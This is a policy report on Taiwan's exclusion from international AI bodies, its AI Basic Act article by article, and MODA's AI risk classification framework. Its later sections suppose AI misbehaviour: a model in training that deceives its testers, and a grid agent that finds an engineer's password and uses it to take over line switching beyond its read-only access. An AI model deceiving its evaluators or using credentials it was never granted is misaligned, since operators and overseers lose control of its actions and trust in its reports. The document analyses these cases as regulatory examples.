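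The panel members advise the chair on the report's content and undertake to "share and promote the findings" in their own countries. Rwanda's government, for example, attended Bletchley, so it could nominate someone to explain the findings to its ministries. Taiwanese officials can read the public report but have no nominee to explain it to them. The project recruits the report's writers separately, for their expertise, so a Taiwanese scientist could join them without a government's nomination.

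Membership rules are even less formal in the international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study how to make them safer. The network follows from the Seoul leaders' statement on safety science and first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Neither Taiwan nor China was a founding member.

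Taiwan's absence from the network is harder to explain than its absence from the summits, because China is not a member and the founders did not have to choose between a Chinese delegation and a Taiwanese one. They probably left Taiwan out because the network began with governments that had been in Seoul, and because all of the members have one-China policies and the habits of caution that go with them. Neither reason legally bars Taiwan from joining. Much of the network's work is technical, such as comparing how different institutes test the same model, and a Taiwanese laboratory could take part in that under its own name. Of the bodies that currently exclude Taiwan, this one would probably be the easiest for it to join. Taking part would also be useful practice for a chip cap, which would require inspectors from several countries to trust one another's measurements.

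### APEC

Taiwan is a full member of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose 21 members include the United States, China, Japan and South Korea. It joined in 1991, together with China and Hong Kong. APEC calls its members "economies" rather than countries, and Taiwan takes part as Chinese Taipei. This wording allows the Chinese government to sit beside Taiwan's ministers without conceding that they represent a state.

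In August 2025 Taiwan's digital minister, Huang Yen-nun, led a delegation to a meeting of APEC's digital ministers in Incheon, South Korea. All 21 economies took part, according to the delegation's report, *參加亞太經濟合作（APEC）電信暨資訊工作小組第71次會議暨數位部長會議報告書* (Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2025). The ministers issued a joint statement on digital technology and AI. The economies had discussed a draft on 2 August, two days before the ministers met, so Taiwan could try to influence the wording, an opportunity it did not have at any of the AI summits.

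The contrast with the UN is clearest in the lower-level meetings that came first. In Incheon, a director from Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security chaired the security and trust subgroup's session at APEC's telecommunications working group. Chinese officials presented a proposal at that session on developing AI safely for inclusive growth. Taiwan also took part in the working group's routine business. When Australia proposed merging some subgroups to save time, Taiwan's delegates suggested that the subgroups meet once a year instead of twice.

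APEC's discussions have been less useful as a guide to what its members think about advanced AI risk. The ministers' three themes were innovation, wider access to digital services, and a safe and trustworthy digital and AI "ecosystem". The third could cover almost anything, and the Taiwanese ministry's summary of the statement does not mention catastrophic misuse or loss of control. When delegates in the working group did talk about AI safety, they mostly had ordinary product faults in mind. Singapore described a testing framework for four problems:

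- false answers, known as hallucinations
- undesirable outputs
- leaks of private data
- prompts that trick a model into misbehaving

These are real problems, and some of the tests would also help with more dangerous models. But a government could support all of this work without believing that AI might escape human control.

South Korea also used its year as host to promote an APEC AI Initiative, which the leaders adopted in Gyeongju in the autumn of 2025. Taiwan's president sends an envoy to APEC leaders' meetings instead of attending, so Taiwan was represented there too. Like the ministers' statement, the initiative is not binding. Taiwan's seat in APEC is therefore good evidence that Beijing can tolerate Taiwanese officials in a discussion of AI, but not that it would accept them as parties to a binding agreement.

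China's role as APEC host in 2026 makes Taiwan's position more difficult. The host manages invitations, entry permits and seating, and can make attendance awkward for a member without disputing its membership. In Incheon, Chinese delegates told the working group that they planned to hold its next meeting in person, alongside the first meeting of APEC's senior officials in 2026. They also planned a telecommunications ministers' meeting to continue the discussions on digital technology and AI, but had not settled the dates or places. Beijing says Taiwan may take part only in line with the one-China principle and the memorandum under which it joined in 1991. Taipei wants the same treatment and safety guarantees as every other member.

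When China hosted the APEC leaders' meeting in Shanghai in 2001, it rejected the envoy Taiwan had chosen, and Taiwan stayed away. In 2014, when relations were much warmer, Taiwan's envoy attended the meeting in Beijing. Relations are now poor again, and China is due to host the leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026. If it refuses Taiwan's envoy there, even the formula of admitting Taiwan as an "economy" will look less dependable as a model for a chip agreement.

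### The Freedom Online Coalition

The Freedom Online Coalition is a group of governments that promise to protect human rights on the internet. It had 41 members by September 2024, and China is not among them. Taiwan has been an observer since 2023. The members decide whom to admit, so neither UN practice nor a Chinese veto prevents Taiwan from joining. They have still kept Taiwan as an observer, probably because full membership would raise the question, for each of them, of whether to recognize Taiwan as a state.

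Observers can sign the coalition's statements. In 2025 Taiwan's government signed three, including one on AI and human rights, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *International AI Initiatives*. So although Taiwan has signed none of the summit declarations, it has joined other governments in a formal text about AI. According to the ministry's short summary of that text, AI must not grow "without appropriate safeguards", and governments should build rules around human rights so that people do not use the technology for surveillance or discrimination. The summary does not mention models that escape human control or help someone build a weapon. Taipei's signature is good evidence that it opposes the abuse of AI by governments, but it is no more informative about its views on advanced AI risk than a signature on the Paris or New Delhi texts would be.

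The coalition's ministers had come a little closer to the subject a year earlier, when they met in New York on 23 September 2024 to discuss AI and human rights. Most of the speakers' examples were of harm that had already happened. The Dutch foreign minister, Caspar Veldkamp, described how an algorithm in his country had wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud. But Colombia's technology minister, Mauricio Lizcano, worried that AI could slip beyond human control, and a representative of the AI company Anthropic explained its policy of not releasing models that fail its safety standards. Huang spoke more generally to other participants, stressing accountability, transparency, fairness, privacy and security, and saying that governments should work together on the risks AI might bring. This account comes from *出席自由線上聯盟（Freedom Online Coalition, FOC）2024 年部長會議暨相關會議* (2024), another official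 trip report by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs.

The rest of Huang's trip illustrates how Taiwan's government takes part in UN affairs from outside. On 22 September 2024, the day the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, Huang was in New York at Google's reception for visitors to the Assembly, where the guests discussed the compact. The evening before, he had attended a party at the American Museum of Natural History at the invitation of the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs. UN officials were evidently willing to meet a Taiwanese minister socially, outside UN premises.

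At a dinner for Taiwan's allies on 23 September, Huang went further, saying that Taiwan could contribute its experience in digital governance and cybersecurity if it could be part of the UN's Summit of the Future, the meeting that produced the compact. His ministry's report then recommended that Taiwan help draw up frameworks such as the compact. The report also contains a recommendation on multilateral cooperation over AI and international standards, but the ministry has withheld that recommendation's text as confidential. Taipei may therefore have had more specific plans for AI bodies than its public requests suggest.

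Beijing answers such requests with its broad reading of Resolution 2758, whatever the subject of the meeting. Taipei argues that Taiwan would be useful because it knows a lot about cybersecurity and makes the chips. That argument has not persuaded the UN Secretariat, whose officials have never claimed that Taiwan has nothing to contribute. It might work better with the safety institutes or the sponsors of the International AI Safety Report, because they can admit a Taiwanese expert without taking a position on who governs China.

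## What the AI Basic Act requires, article by article

Taiwan's government had no part in writing the AI texts of the summits or the UN, so its own legislation is a better guide to its official position. The main law is the AI Basic Act, which some official pages call the Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act. The legislature passed the 20-article act on 23 December 2025, and it took effect when President Lai Ching-te promulgated it on 14 January 2026. In Taiwan, a basic act sets policy and principles for a field, and ministries and legislators must then carry these out through more specific laws.

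### How the bill became law

Twenty-one legislators proposed Taiwan's first AI bill in May 2019, according to *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護* by Chang Chung-hsin (章忠信, 2026), who teaches law part-time in Taipei and advises the government on copyright. The government took five more years to produce its own draft. *The Enactment of Taiwan AI Basic Act* (Yu, Hsieh and Liu, 2026) attributes much of the delay to a "wait-and-see" strategy, in which officials watched how other countries regulated AI. Taiwan's representative office in Singapore helped produce that report, which is close to an official defence of the Act.

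The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), the government's science agency, announced a draft of the act on 15 July 2024, according to *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading* by the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA). The NSTC sent the draft to the Cabinet that October. On 26 February 2025 the Cabinet handed the bill to MODA, reasoning that AI raised questions of national security and high-risk uses, and that MODA already handled risk management and data governance. The Cabinet approved MODA's version and sent it to the legislature on 28 August 2025. Legislators submitted as many as 14 versions of their own, according to Chuang and Kuo's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act passed, but poses further questions about AI regulations*, published by the technology news site Digitimes.

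The parties also disagreed about which body should be in charge. The Cabinet's bill named none, and the ruling Democratic Progressive Party, which has no majority in the legislature, argued that basic laws traditionally do not name one. The two opposition parties, the Kuomintang and the Taiwan People's Party, outvoted it and made the NSTC the central authority, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025). Legislators also insisted on a national AI committee under the premier. The Cabinet replied that its existing meetings between ministries could handle a major AI incident, but Chang writes that the legislature did not accept this.

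The division of work is awkward. The NSTC is the central authority, but MODA writes the risk framework, supplies testing tools and advises other ministries on which uses are high-risk. Tseng, in *Taiwan's strategic leap into AI*, calls the NSTC the primary regulator but notes that MODA has many of the critical operational duties. Choosing the NSTC also somewhat affects how officials will read the law. The NSTC's job is to promote research, and Yu and colleagues conclude that legislators built "an innovation-oriented ethos" into the Act by choosing it.

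### What counts as AI, and whom the Act binds

Taiwan's Presidential Office published the promulgated text as *人工智慧基本法* (2026). Article 3 defines AI as a system that can operate autonomously and uses input or sensing, machine learning and algorithms to pursue explicit or implicit goals. Its output, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, must affect a physical or virtual environment. Tseng, a partner at the Taiwanese law firm Lee and Li, considers this definition close to the one in the EU's AI Act.

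The definition covers both spam filters and the most capable general-purpose models, and no later article distinguishes between them. It does not cover AI accelerators, the components that such systems run on.

Nearly every article has "the government" as its subject. Chang concludes that the Act binds public bodies but not private companies or individuals. It will affect companies only when a ministry writes a rule for them or applies an existing law. Under Article 2, each ministry handles AI in its own field, so the health ministry deals with medical AI and the financial regulator with AI in banking.

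### Principles and harms: Articles 4 and 5

Article 4 lists seven principles for the government to follow as it promotes AI:

- sustainable development and well-being
- human autonomy
- privacy and data governance
- security and safety
- transparency and explainability
- fairness and non-discrimination
- accountability

According to Yu and colleagues, the drafters drew these principles from international documents, including the OECD's recommendation on AI and the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. Taiwan had no seat in the negotiations over those documents.

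Two of the seven principles bear on advanced AI risk. The principle of human autonomy mostly concerns personal rights and cultural values, but it also includes allowing human oversight. The NSTC's minister, Wu Cheng-wen, interpreted it generously when addressing fears that AI could wipe out humanity. He said it means that AI must not control human destiny, according to *AI恐將消滅人類？*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN. The principle of security and safety is more concrete. It calls for protection against attacks and for robust, safe systems, and it applies to research and development as well as to finished products. But the Act sets no test for whether a system is safe enough.

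Under Article 5, the government should avoid uses of AI that injure people's lives, bodies, freedom or property, or that damage social order, national security or the environment. The article also covers bias, discrimination, false advertising and misinformation. The duty falls on the government, though Focus Taiwan's summary, in which AI applications "must not" do these things, makes the article sound like a ban. Because the article ends with a reference to breaches of existing law, it may cover only harms that other statutes already forbid.

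Under the second paragraph of Article 5, an AI product or system must carry a clear notice or warning if a ministry, after consulting MODA, finds that it is a high-risk application. This is the closest the Act comes to imposing a duty on companies, but it carries no penalty. The Act does not define "high-risk" and leaves the ministries to decide what qualifies.

### The premier's committee and the promotion of AI: Articles 6 to 15

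Article 6 creates the National AI Strategy Special Committee. The premier convenes scholars, industry and civil-society representatives, ministers and local leaders to coordinate AI policy and draw up a national guideline. The committee must meet at least once a year, and whenever there is a sudden emergency or major incident. If a powerful AI system got out of control, this emergency meeting would be the Act's only special procedure, and the Act gives the officials who attend no new power to shut anything down.

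Much of the middle of the Act aims to expand AI. Ministries should teach AI skills (Article 7), encourage cooperation on talent and infrastructure (8), budget generously within their means (9) and support the industry with subsidies, investment and tax breaks (10). They must publish the results of that support every year. Articles 13 to 15 cover opening up data, protecting personal information and helping workers who lose their jobs to AI.

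Article 11 has caused more argument. It requires the government to support the development, training and testing of AI. It adds that when rules conflict, officials should give priority to new technologies and services, so long as they respect the seven principles. This clause was not in the Cabinet's bill but came from two groups of legislators. One group's version also called for amending other laws where necessary.

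Chang thinks an AI company cannot use Article 11 to escape a stricter law, though a literal reading might allow it. Under Taiwan's general statute on legislation, a specific law takes precedence over a general one, and a basic act does not outrank a specific law such as the Copyright Act. He also complains that the clause does not identify which rules are in conflict. Chang is concerned with protecting copyright, but by the same reasoning, a later law restricting large training runs would presumably prevail over Article 11 too. The clause is more likely to matter when an official has to interpret a vague regulation.

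Article 12 is a single sentence stating that the government should work to promote international cooperation and should collaborate with the private sector on new uses of AI. It does not mention treaties, safety research or Taiwan's exclusion from international bodies, but it would give a ministry a legal reason to seek a place in the network of AI safety institutes or to adopt a foreign standard on its own.

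### Rules, liability and deadlines: Articles 16 to 19

Article 16, on which the Act depends heavily, requires MODA to promote a framework for classifying AI risks that fits with international standards. Other ministries then use the framework to write rules for their own fields where they see a need, and help industries write codes of conduct. MODA issued the Risk Framework on 7 July 2026, according to *數發部公告AI風險分類框架 助各部會識別評估與應對* (2026), from Taiwan's Central News Agency (CNA).

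Article 16 also requires ministries to restrict or ban uses of AI that cause the harms in Article 5, but only "in accordance with" existing laws and regulations. A ministry that wanted to ban a use of AI would therefore need another statute that gives it the power to do so.

Article 17 requires the government to make clear who is liable when high-risk AI applications cause harm, and to set up some form of relief, compensation or insurance. Its second paragraph exempts research and development before actual use. That exemption ends when a developer tests the system in a real environment or uses the results to provide a product or service. The exemption covers only Article 17's liability provisions, but the rest of the Act requires almost nothing of developers.

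Under Article 18, every public body must review its laws and measures. Where these conflict with the Act, or where no rule exists, the government has two years to finish the changes. MODA's deputy minister, Hou Yi-hsiu, puts the deadline at 13 January 2028. Until then, a ministry that finds a gap in its rules must consult the NSTC and apply the law in keeping with the Act. The NSTC has this advisory role, rather than MODA, because of how the fight over the central authority ended. Article 19 requires public bodies to assess the risks of the AI they use and to adopt rules or internal controls for it.

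### What the text leaves out

The Act contains no fines or other penalties. Chang therefore classes it as soft law, unlike the AI laws of the EU and South Korea, which both have penalties. Legislators argued over whether to punish developers or users, but left penalties out of the final text.

The Act also places no special duties on the developers of the largest models. They do not have to register, test for dangerous capabilities, report incidents or let inspectors in. The Chinese text does not contain the words for "model", "chip", "semiconductor" or "computing power". The closest term to the last three is "infrastructure", which the government is supposed to build.

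The AI Basic Act also sets no computing-power threshold. Such thresholds are a common way to identify the most capable models, because developers can estimate before training roughly how many calculations it will take. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents.

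### A large training run under the Act

Suppose a company fills a data centre in southern Taiwan with 50,000 accelerators, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second. It trains a general-purpose model for 120 days, and the chips average 40 percent of their top speed. The training run uses 50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 120 × 86,400 (the number of seconds in a day), or about 2 × 10²⁶ calculations, which is twenty times the EU's threshold.

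Before the training run begins, the AI Basic Act doesn't require the company to notify anyone or get a licence. The company would need the usual permissions for its building and electricity. It might qualify for public money, since Articles 10 and 11 direct the government to support AI infrastructure and training. Copyright could well be the strictest law at this stage. Taiwan's intellectual property office wrote in June 2023 that training a model on large numbers of works involves copying them and requires the owners' permission.

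The company's engineers might find, halfway through, that the model is good at planning cyberattacks and tries to deceive its testers. The principle of security and safety applies to research, but it guides the government and does not oblige the company to stop. The company would not have to tell anyone what it found. If the premier learned of it from the press, he could call the emergency meeting, but his ministers would then have to look in other laws for a power to intervene.

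If the model reached outside computers during a test, criminal and civil law would apply as usual. It is less clear whether the exemption in Article 17 would still hold, because an accidental escape is neither a planned test in a real environment nor the supply of a service. It is also unclear whether the exemption would hold if the company never released the model but used it to write its own software. A lawyer could argue either that this is "actual application" or that the company is still doing research.

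The Act begins to matter when someone uses the finished model for a particular job. If a Taiwanese bank used the model to decide on loans, the financial regulator could consult MODA and declare the use high-risk. A warning would then be compulsory, and the regulator would have to settle who pays for wrongful refusals. These duties would apply to the lending system, leaving the underlying model no more regulated than before. If the company sold access to the model only to foreign customers, Taiwanese ministries might never examine it.

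### The argument over a law of principles

Supporters of the Act would defend some of this. Yu and colleagues argue that detailed rules for a particular technology can soon become outdated, while officials can apply stable principles through testing, purchasing requirements and guidance for each industry. They also support the Act's focus on how AI is used, because a model is less dangerous when it summarises a company's documents than when it decides which patients a hospital treats first. Stanford CDDRL's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia* presents the law as an example for other governments in the region.

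Tsai Fu-lung, who heads MODA's cybersecurity agency, similarly said that guidance issued today may soon need revising, and that most countries are therefore relying on risk guidelines and standards for now, according to UDN's *暴走的AI問題篇／法規追不上 風險步步升*. In the same report, a professor at the University of Macau disagreed that a few abstract moral principles will keep AI under control. He also wanted a wider range of people to help write the rules, so that those who already profit from AI do not set them alone.

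Chang is more troubled by the Act's failure to spell out people's basic rights in dealing with AI than by its lack of penalties, and he expects general declarations of policy to achieve little. Chuang and Kuo report practical objections, such as the new committee's overlap with existing Cabinet meetings and the lack of a regulatory impact study for the bill.

The defenders' case is strong for AI in banks, hospitals and offices, because regulators already supervise those places, know their risks and can write suitable rules under existing laws. It is much weaker for a large training run, because the model has no use yet and the Act does not say which ministry's "field" the run would fall in. The worry about outdated rules also does not justify leaving out a reporting duty, because the legislature could have written the duty into the Act and let MODA adjust the computing threshold by regulation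 every year.

Ministries may still fill this gap. Su Chen-kang, a deputy minister at the NSTC, said in September 2026 that the government would spend the two-year period writing rules on risk management and data governance, both for developing AI models and for using them in industry. UDN's *全球掀AI放緩論* reported this after journalists asked how American calls to slow AI development might affect Taiwan. Su did not say which ministry would regulate developers or under which law. The work so far has focused on how AI is used.

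### What the government has done so far

When the legislature passed the Act, it also adopted a resolution giving the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) and other agencies three months to assess AI's effects on children, gender equality and human rights. The human rights assessment, MODA's *AI 應用發展人權影響評估報告* (2026), was prepared quickly. It records that officials held their first meeting on 23 January, collected 38 questionnaires from experts and agencies by mid-February, and planned to send the result to the legislature on 20 March.

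The respondents rated the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios from 1 to 5, and MODA multiplied the two averages to get each scenario's risk score. The three highest scores went to AI that makes cyberattacks easier (19.11), AI that generates illegal or harmful content (18.96) and deepfakes that impersonate people (18.60). MODA cautions that the scores are relative judgments by one group of experts, and that it had no time to consult many of the people AI directly affects.

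The survey is a poor measure of what Taiwanese experts think about losing control of AI. Its questionnaire described a type of risk in which highly autonomous systems improve themselves and escape human control, but the scenario that respondents scored under that heading was about algorithms designed for goals such as faster screening and better-targeted messages. Another scenario, which included AI that deceives people and evades oversight, came thirteenth with a score of 15.19. MODA's table shows that experts rated this scenario lower for impact (3.67) than for likelihood (4.14). MODA's comments say the reverse, which would suggest that experts were alarmed about a rare but grave danger.

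The premier's committee held its first meeting on 23 June 2026. Its members include ministry heads, six local leaders and the chairman of the display maker AUO, according to UDN's *國家人工智慧戰略特別委員今首次會議 卓揆定調主權AI涵蓋這些範圍*. The mayors of Taipei, Taichung and Hsinchu did not attend, according to NOWnews' *卓榮泰主持國家AI戰略委員會首次會議 成員蔣萬安、盧秀燕都缺席*. The committee approved the national AI guideline in principle, and Premier Cho Jung-tai asked the NSTC to revise its wording and submit it to the Cabinet for final approval.

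The guideline is mainly a plan for growth. Its central goal is "sovereign AI", meaning AI built on Taiwanese data and democratic values, with education, health care, finance and justice as the first fields. Cho wants Taiwan to become known for using AI well, not only for making the hardware. To achieve this, the government will expand computing power and energy supply, among other things, through a four-year programme worth more than NT$130 billion. For safety, the plan includes secure data, secure services and a system for testing AI. None of the measures NOWnews describes would slow or limit the most capable systems.

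On 31 July Vice-Premier Cheng Li-chun announced that the Cabinet would set up a group on sovereign AI and data governance, and that deputy heads of ministries would serve as chief data officers, according to UDN's *鄭麗君：行政院將組「資料長聯盟」 建構主權AI*. The ministries' regulatory work has a longer timetable. The dates below come from Chung (2026), *Executive Yuan announces new AI committee*, and from Hou's briefing on 9 September, covered in UDN's *數發部AI風險檢核系統 協助各部會盤點法規調適*.

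| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| July 2026 | Public bodies assess the risks of their own AI use |
| End of 2026 | Eight priority agencies assess AI uses in their fields |
| End of June 2027 | Ministries finish a first review of their laws |
| 13 January 2028 | Government completes new and revised rules |

The eight agencies are the ministries of health, justice, economic affairs, education, transport and labour, plus the financial and communications regulators. MODA has built an online system that guides their officials through the assessment. By September, the system held 147 uses of AI. If officials judge that a use could do serious harm, for instance to national security, life or basic rights, the system treats it as high-risk.

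Hou said high-risk uses should carry at least three duties: to disclose the use of AI, provide redress and arrange insurance, according to UDN's *「AI 風險分類」線上檢核系統 數發部攜手八大部會年底完成*. This goes a little beyond Article 17 of the Act, which lists relief, compensation and insurance as alternatives. This suggests MODA intends to read the law fairly strictly where it can.

Progress varies a good deal between agencies. The labour ministry, which began working with MODA in December 2025, is the furthest ahead, but it was still drafting its guidelines in September. Yu and colleagues expect the guidelines to require employers to tell workers when they introduce AI. MODA had drafted guidance on labelling AI-generated content by March 2026. Hou admitted that some other agencies may not yet recognise that AI poses risks in their fields, so MODA is offering them individual consultations and questionnaires for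 trade associations.

Hou also discussed AI agents, systems that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. MODA counts them as applications, so the Risk Framework already covers them, and some agencies have entered uses that involve them. Hou wants to add rules on agents to the government's own AI guidelines, but said countries will have to set common standards, for example on how an agent proves its identity across borders.

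## How Taiwan's risk framework describes the dangers of advanced AI

Hou could treat agents as already covered because the Risk Framework has a category for them. MODA began studying the framework in 2025, alongside the bill for the AI Basic Act. It sent a draft to the Cabinet in March 2026 and, after the Cabinet approved it, issued version 1.0 as *人工智慧風險分類框架* on 7 July. Tseng notes in *Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework* that this was the second day of the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva.

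The framework is probably the strongest written evidence of how Taiwan's government sees the dangers of AI. Taiwanese officials chose its contents, the Cabinet approved it, and ministries must follow it when they write rules under Article 16. The dangers it lists include AI systems that deceive people, acquire resources on their own and get out of control.

### Four steps and twenty kinds of risk

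Each ministry follows four steps. First, it lists how the industries it supervises use AI or plan to, noting the technology involved and the people affected. Second, it compares each use with a table of 20 risk types and marks the ones that apply. Third, it judges whether any of these could cause severe harm. Fourth, it checks whether existing rules deal with the risks and plans new measures where they don't. A ministry repeats all four steps for every use, so a bank's loan software and its customer-service chatbot need separate forms.

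| Group | Risk types |
|---|---|
| A. Flaws in the system's technical design | A1 security holes and attacks; A2 lack of transparency; A3 behaviour that departs from human intent and social values; A4 dangerous capabilities; A5 privacy violations; A6 infringement of intellectual property; A7 unfair discrimination; A8 false or misleading information |
| B. Problems in operation and human use | B1 over-reliance and unsafe use; B2 loss of human autonomy; B3 illegal content; B4 fraud and deepfakes; B5 use in cyberattacks; B6 AI agents acting beyond their authority |
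| C. Effects on society and the environment | C1 unbalanced competition between companies and between states; C2 concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits; C3 inequality and worse jobs; C4 loss of value in human creative work; C5 environmental harm; C6 cognitive warfare and information sovereignty |

MODA promises to review the list regularly and tells ministries to watch for risks that are not on it. MODA does not rank the 20 types of risk. The ministries may well start with deepfakes because, according to CNA, experts put them among the top three risks in all three government impact assessments, which cover children, human rights and gender.

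### The four types closest to advanced AI risk

Type A3 is the framework's version of what researchers call misalignment. MODA describes systems that behave contrary to their developers' intentions or to society's ethics because their goals were set wrongly, with results that are unexpected and hard to correct.

Type A4 covers abilities that could cause major harm: deceiving or manipulating people, acquiring resources autonomously, and developing new abilities. MODA accepts that a system may have such abilities by design, develop them by itself or learn them from its environment. If someone misuses the system or it gets out of control, the damage could be large-scale and hard to foresee. This passage is the closest in the framework to the warnings in the Bletchley Declaration.

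Type B6 concerns AI agents. An agent may drift from its instructions because its goal was incomplete or its surroundings changed, and may gain access to systems without authorisation. Several agents can also trigger one another in a chain reaction too fast for people to intervene.

Type C1 covers companies and states that seek an advantage by rushing systems into use before testing them enough, which makes unsafe products more likely to reach the market.

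An appendix gives examples of severe harm under six headings. It has none for these four types under the sixth heading, the environment.

| Type | National security | Basic rights | Life | Property | Social order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3 | None | Conduct that systematically violates personal dignity | None | None | Algorithms damage public ethical standards |
| A4 | AI generates information on controlled dangerous substances, or helps someone obtain it | None | A system out of control causes an industrial or traffic accident | Paralysis of the national financial clearing and settlement system | Large-scale unrest or regional conflict |
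| B6 | An agent enters government or critical infrastructure systems without authority | None | An agent in a hospital or factory carries out commands that endanger people | Unauthorised financial transactions cause major losses | Agents trigger a chain of service failures that is hard to stop |
| C1 | A few suppliers control core AI technology, so supply could be cut off | None | None | None | Key industries suffer losses when supply stops |

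These examples are only illustrations, and MODA tells ministries to judge each case for themselves, but they suggest what officials had in mind. The examples for A3 are vague and involve no deaths, although a system with the wrong goals is one of the main ways researchers think AI could become catastrophic. The examples for A4 are much graver, but the deaths come from an accident at a plant or on a road, and nothing in the table resembles a permanent loss of human control.

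The definition of C1 is about haste, but both of its examples are about dependence on a few suppliers. An official who relied on the table would look for supply problems and could easily miss a company that skipped its safety tests. The examples also describe how other countries might see Taiwan's position in chips, though here Taiwan is presumably the customer of a foreign supplier.

### Where the list comes from

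The framework does not cite a source for its 20 types, but most closely match a list from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) reviewed existing classifications of AI risk and combined them into one. The current online version, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, draws on 74 earlier frameworks and has 24 categories.

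Several of MODA's titles are almost word-for-word translations of those in the MIT list, including "Overreliance and unsafe use" (B1) and "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" (C2). The definitions also overlap. For security holes, both lists mention unauthorised access, data theft or breaches, and manipulation of the system, in that order. MODA almost certainly worked from the MIT list or something based on it. This would fit its duty under the Act to align the framework with international standards, though the MIT list is research that no standards body has adopted as a standard.

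Because MODA borrowed the list, the framework is somewhat weaker evidence of what Taiwanese officials think. It may include A3 and A4 only because MODA adopted a respected list more or less whole. MODA's changes to the list are therefore better evidence of their views than the parts it kept.

MODA softened MIT's account of misalignment. The MIT category is called "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", and its definition includes systems that seek power or copy themselves. MODA's title mentions only behaviour that departs from human intent and social values, and its explanation attributes this to how the goals were set. MODA kept only the cyberattacks from MIT's category for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Only the appendix's line about dangerous substances hints at the fear that AI could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. MODA also left out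 the MIT categories for governance failure, for systems that are not capable or robust enough for their tasks, and for the welfare of AI itself.

Other changes go the opposite way. The MIT list has a category for risks from several AI systems interacting, but no close equivalent to B6, in which a single agent takes access that nobody gave it. MODA's officials seem to have written B6 largely themselves, and its examples are the most concrete of the four types. On this evidence, Taipei takes uncontrolled agents more seriously than misaligned goals, even though misaligned goals can cause a loss of control.

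### The test for high risk

In the third step, officials decide whether a use is high-risk, and MODA made the test strict. A use qualifies if it could cause severe harm, so a ministry need not wait for an accident. Officials must also ignore existing laws, administrative measures and technical protections. A company therefore cannot avoid the label by pointing out that its model refuses dangerous requests or that an employee checks every output.

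This approach suits advanced AI fairly well, because a developer's safeguards may fail and outsiders often cannot tell how good they are. But it could also cover too many systems, since almost any agent with access to payments or machinery could do severe harm without its safeguards. The framework sets no minimum probability and no threshold of deaths or losses for severe harm, so two ministries could judge very similar systems differently.

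Hou defended the lack of a finer scale in September, UDN reported. She said Taiwan "classifies" risks instead of grading them because ministries' circumstances vary too much for one set of grades to determine everyone's duties. In May, she had told reporters that the high-risk categories would refer to EU and other international standards, according to UDN. The finished framework includes the test and the examples but no list of high-risk categories.

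Officials can also answer that it is "still hard to judge" whether a use might cause severe harm. They must then monitor the use, regularly collect data and opinions, and assess it again in the next round. MODA wants them to spot a growing risk early instead of waiting for proof of harm. But this answer also lets a ministry postpone the high-risk duties, and officials would be most tempted to choose it for new and poorly understood abilities, which are the source of advanced AI risk.

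### From self-regulation to prohibition

In the fourth step the ministry again considers the existing safeguards. It rates them as sufficient, partial, insufficient or absent, and fills the gaps in proportion to the risk. The mildest option is to help an industry write its own code of conduct. Ministries can praise companies that adopt one, or favour them in government purchasing.

Stronger measures begin with demands for information and compulsory labels on AI-generated content. If the risk is high enough, a ministry can consider requiring approval before a system goes into operation, an audit by an outside body, technical records, or logs of what the system did. Officials may combine these measures and need not try the mild ones first. The Act's duties on warnings, liability and redress also apply to high-risk uses.

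The framework adds to the Act's conditions for a ban by requiring that current technology be unable to control the risk effectively. The ministry still needs a statute that authorizes the ban, which can be an existing law or a new one.

Ministries must also weigh the downsides of not adopting AI, including missed opportunities and weaker services. On the form, they answer whether each new measure might hold back innovation. While the draft was under discussion in March, the head of MODA's digital strategy department said the ministry was "definitely not" there to pull on the reins, according to UDN's *數發部AI風險分類框架 勞動部金管會等4部會擬先檢視*.

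This is sensible for most uses. A hospital that refuses a good diagnostic tool, for example, may harm patients too. It is harder to apply to type A4, where a company or its customers would enjoy the benefits while the whole population bore a small chance of disaster. The framework does not explain how to weigh the lost benefits against that risk, and officials will find the lost benefits much easier to estimate.

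### An AI agent in the power grid

Suppose a power company gives an AI agent read-only access to sensor data and asks it to shorten power cuts. The agent finds an engineer's password in a maintenance log, uses it to enter the control system and starts switching lines itself. The framework has no procedure for responding to such an incident, so it can help only if officials anticipate it.

The Ministry of Economic Affairs, which supervises electricity, would first describe what the agent is for, which kind of model it runs on, where its data comes from, and who builds, operates and depends on it. Officials would then go through the 20 types. B6 clearly applies. So does A3, because the goal of shortening power cuts did not include leaving the controls alone, and A1, because the password was exposed. They could also mark A4, since the agent might acquire access by itself. C1 would apply if the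 company had cut its testing short to keep up with a competitor.

At the third step, officials would have to disregard any objection the company might make that its operators can disconnect the agent within seconds. The framework also gives unauthorised entry into critical infrastructure as its example of severe harm to national security, so officials would find it hard not to call the use high-risk. One high-risk finding is enough, whatever the form records for the other 19 types.

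At the fourth step, the operators' off-switch counts again, but the ministry might rate it as only partial protection because an agent can act faster than a person can notice. The ministry could then require an outside audit, complete logs and official approval before any agent connects to a grid network. It probably could not justify a ban, since the company could run the agent on computers with no connection to the controls. Officials would also have to record what customers would lose without the agent, such as quicker repairs.

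The process would probably lead to better rules for the power company, but it would do less about the model behind the agent. MODA allows ministries to demand risk management from developers, but the form covers one use in one industry. If a hospital ran the same model, the health ministry would start again with a new form.

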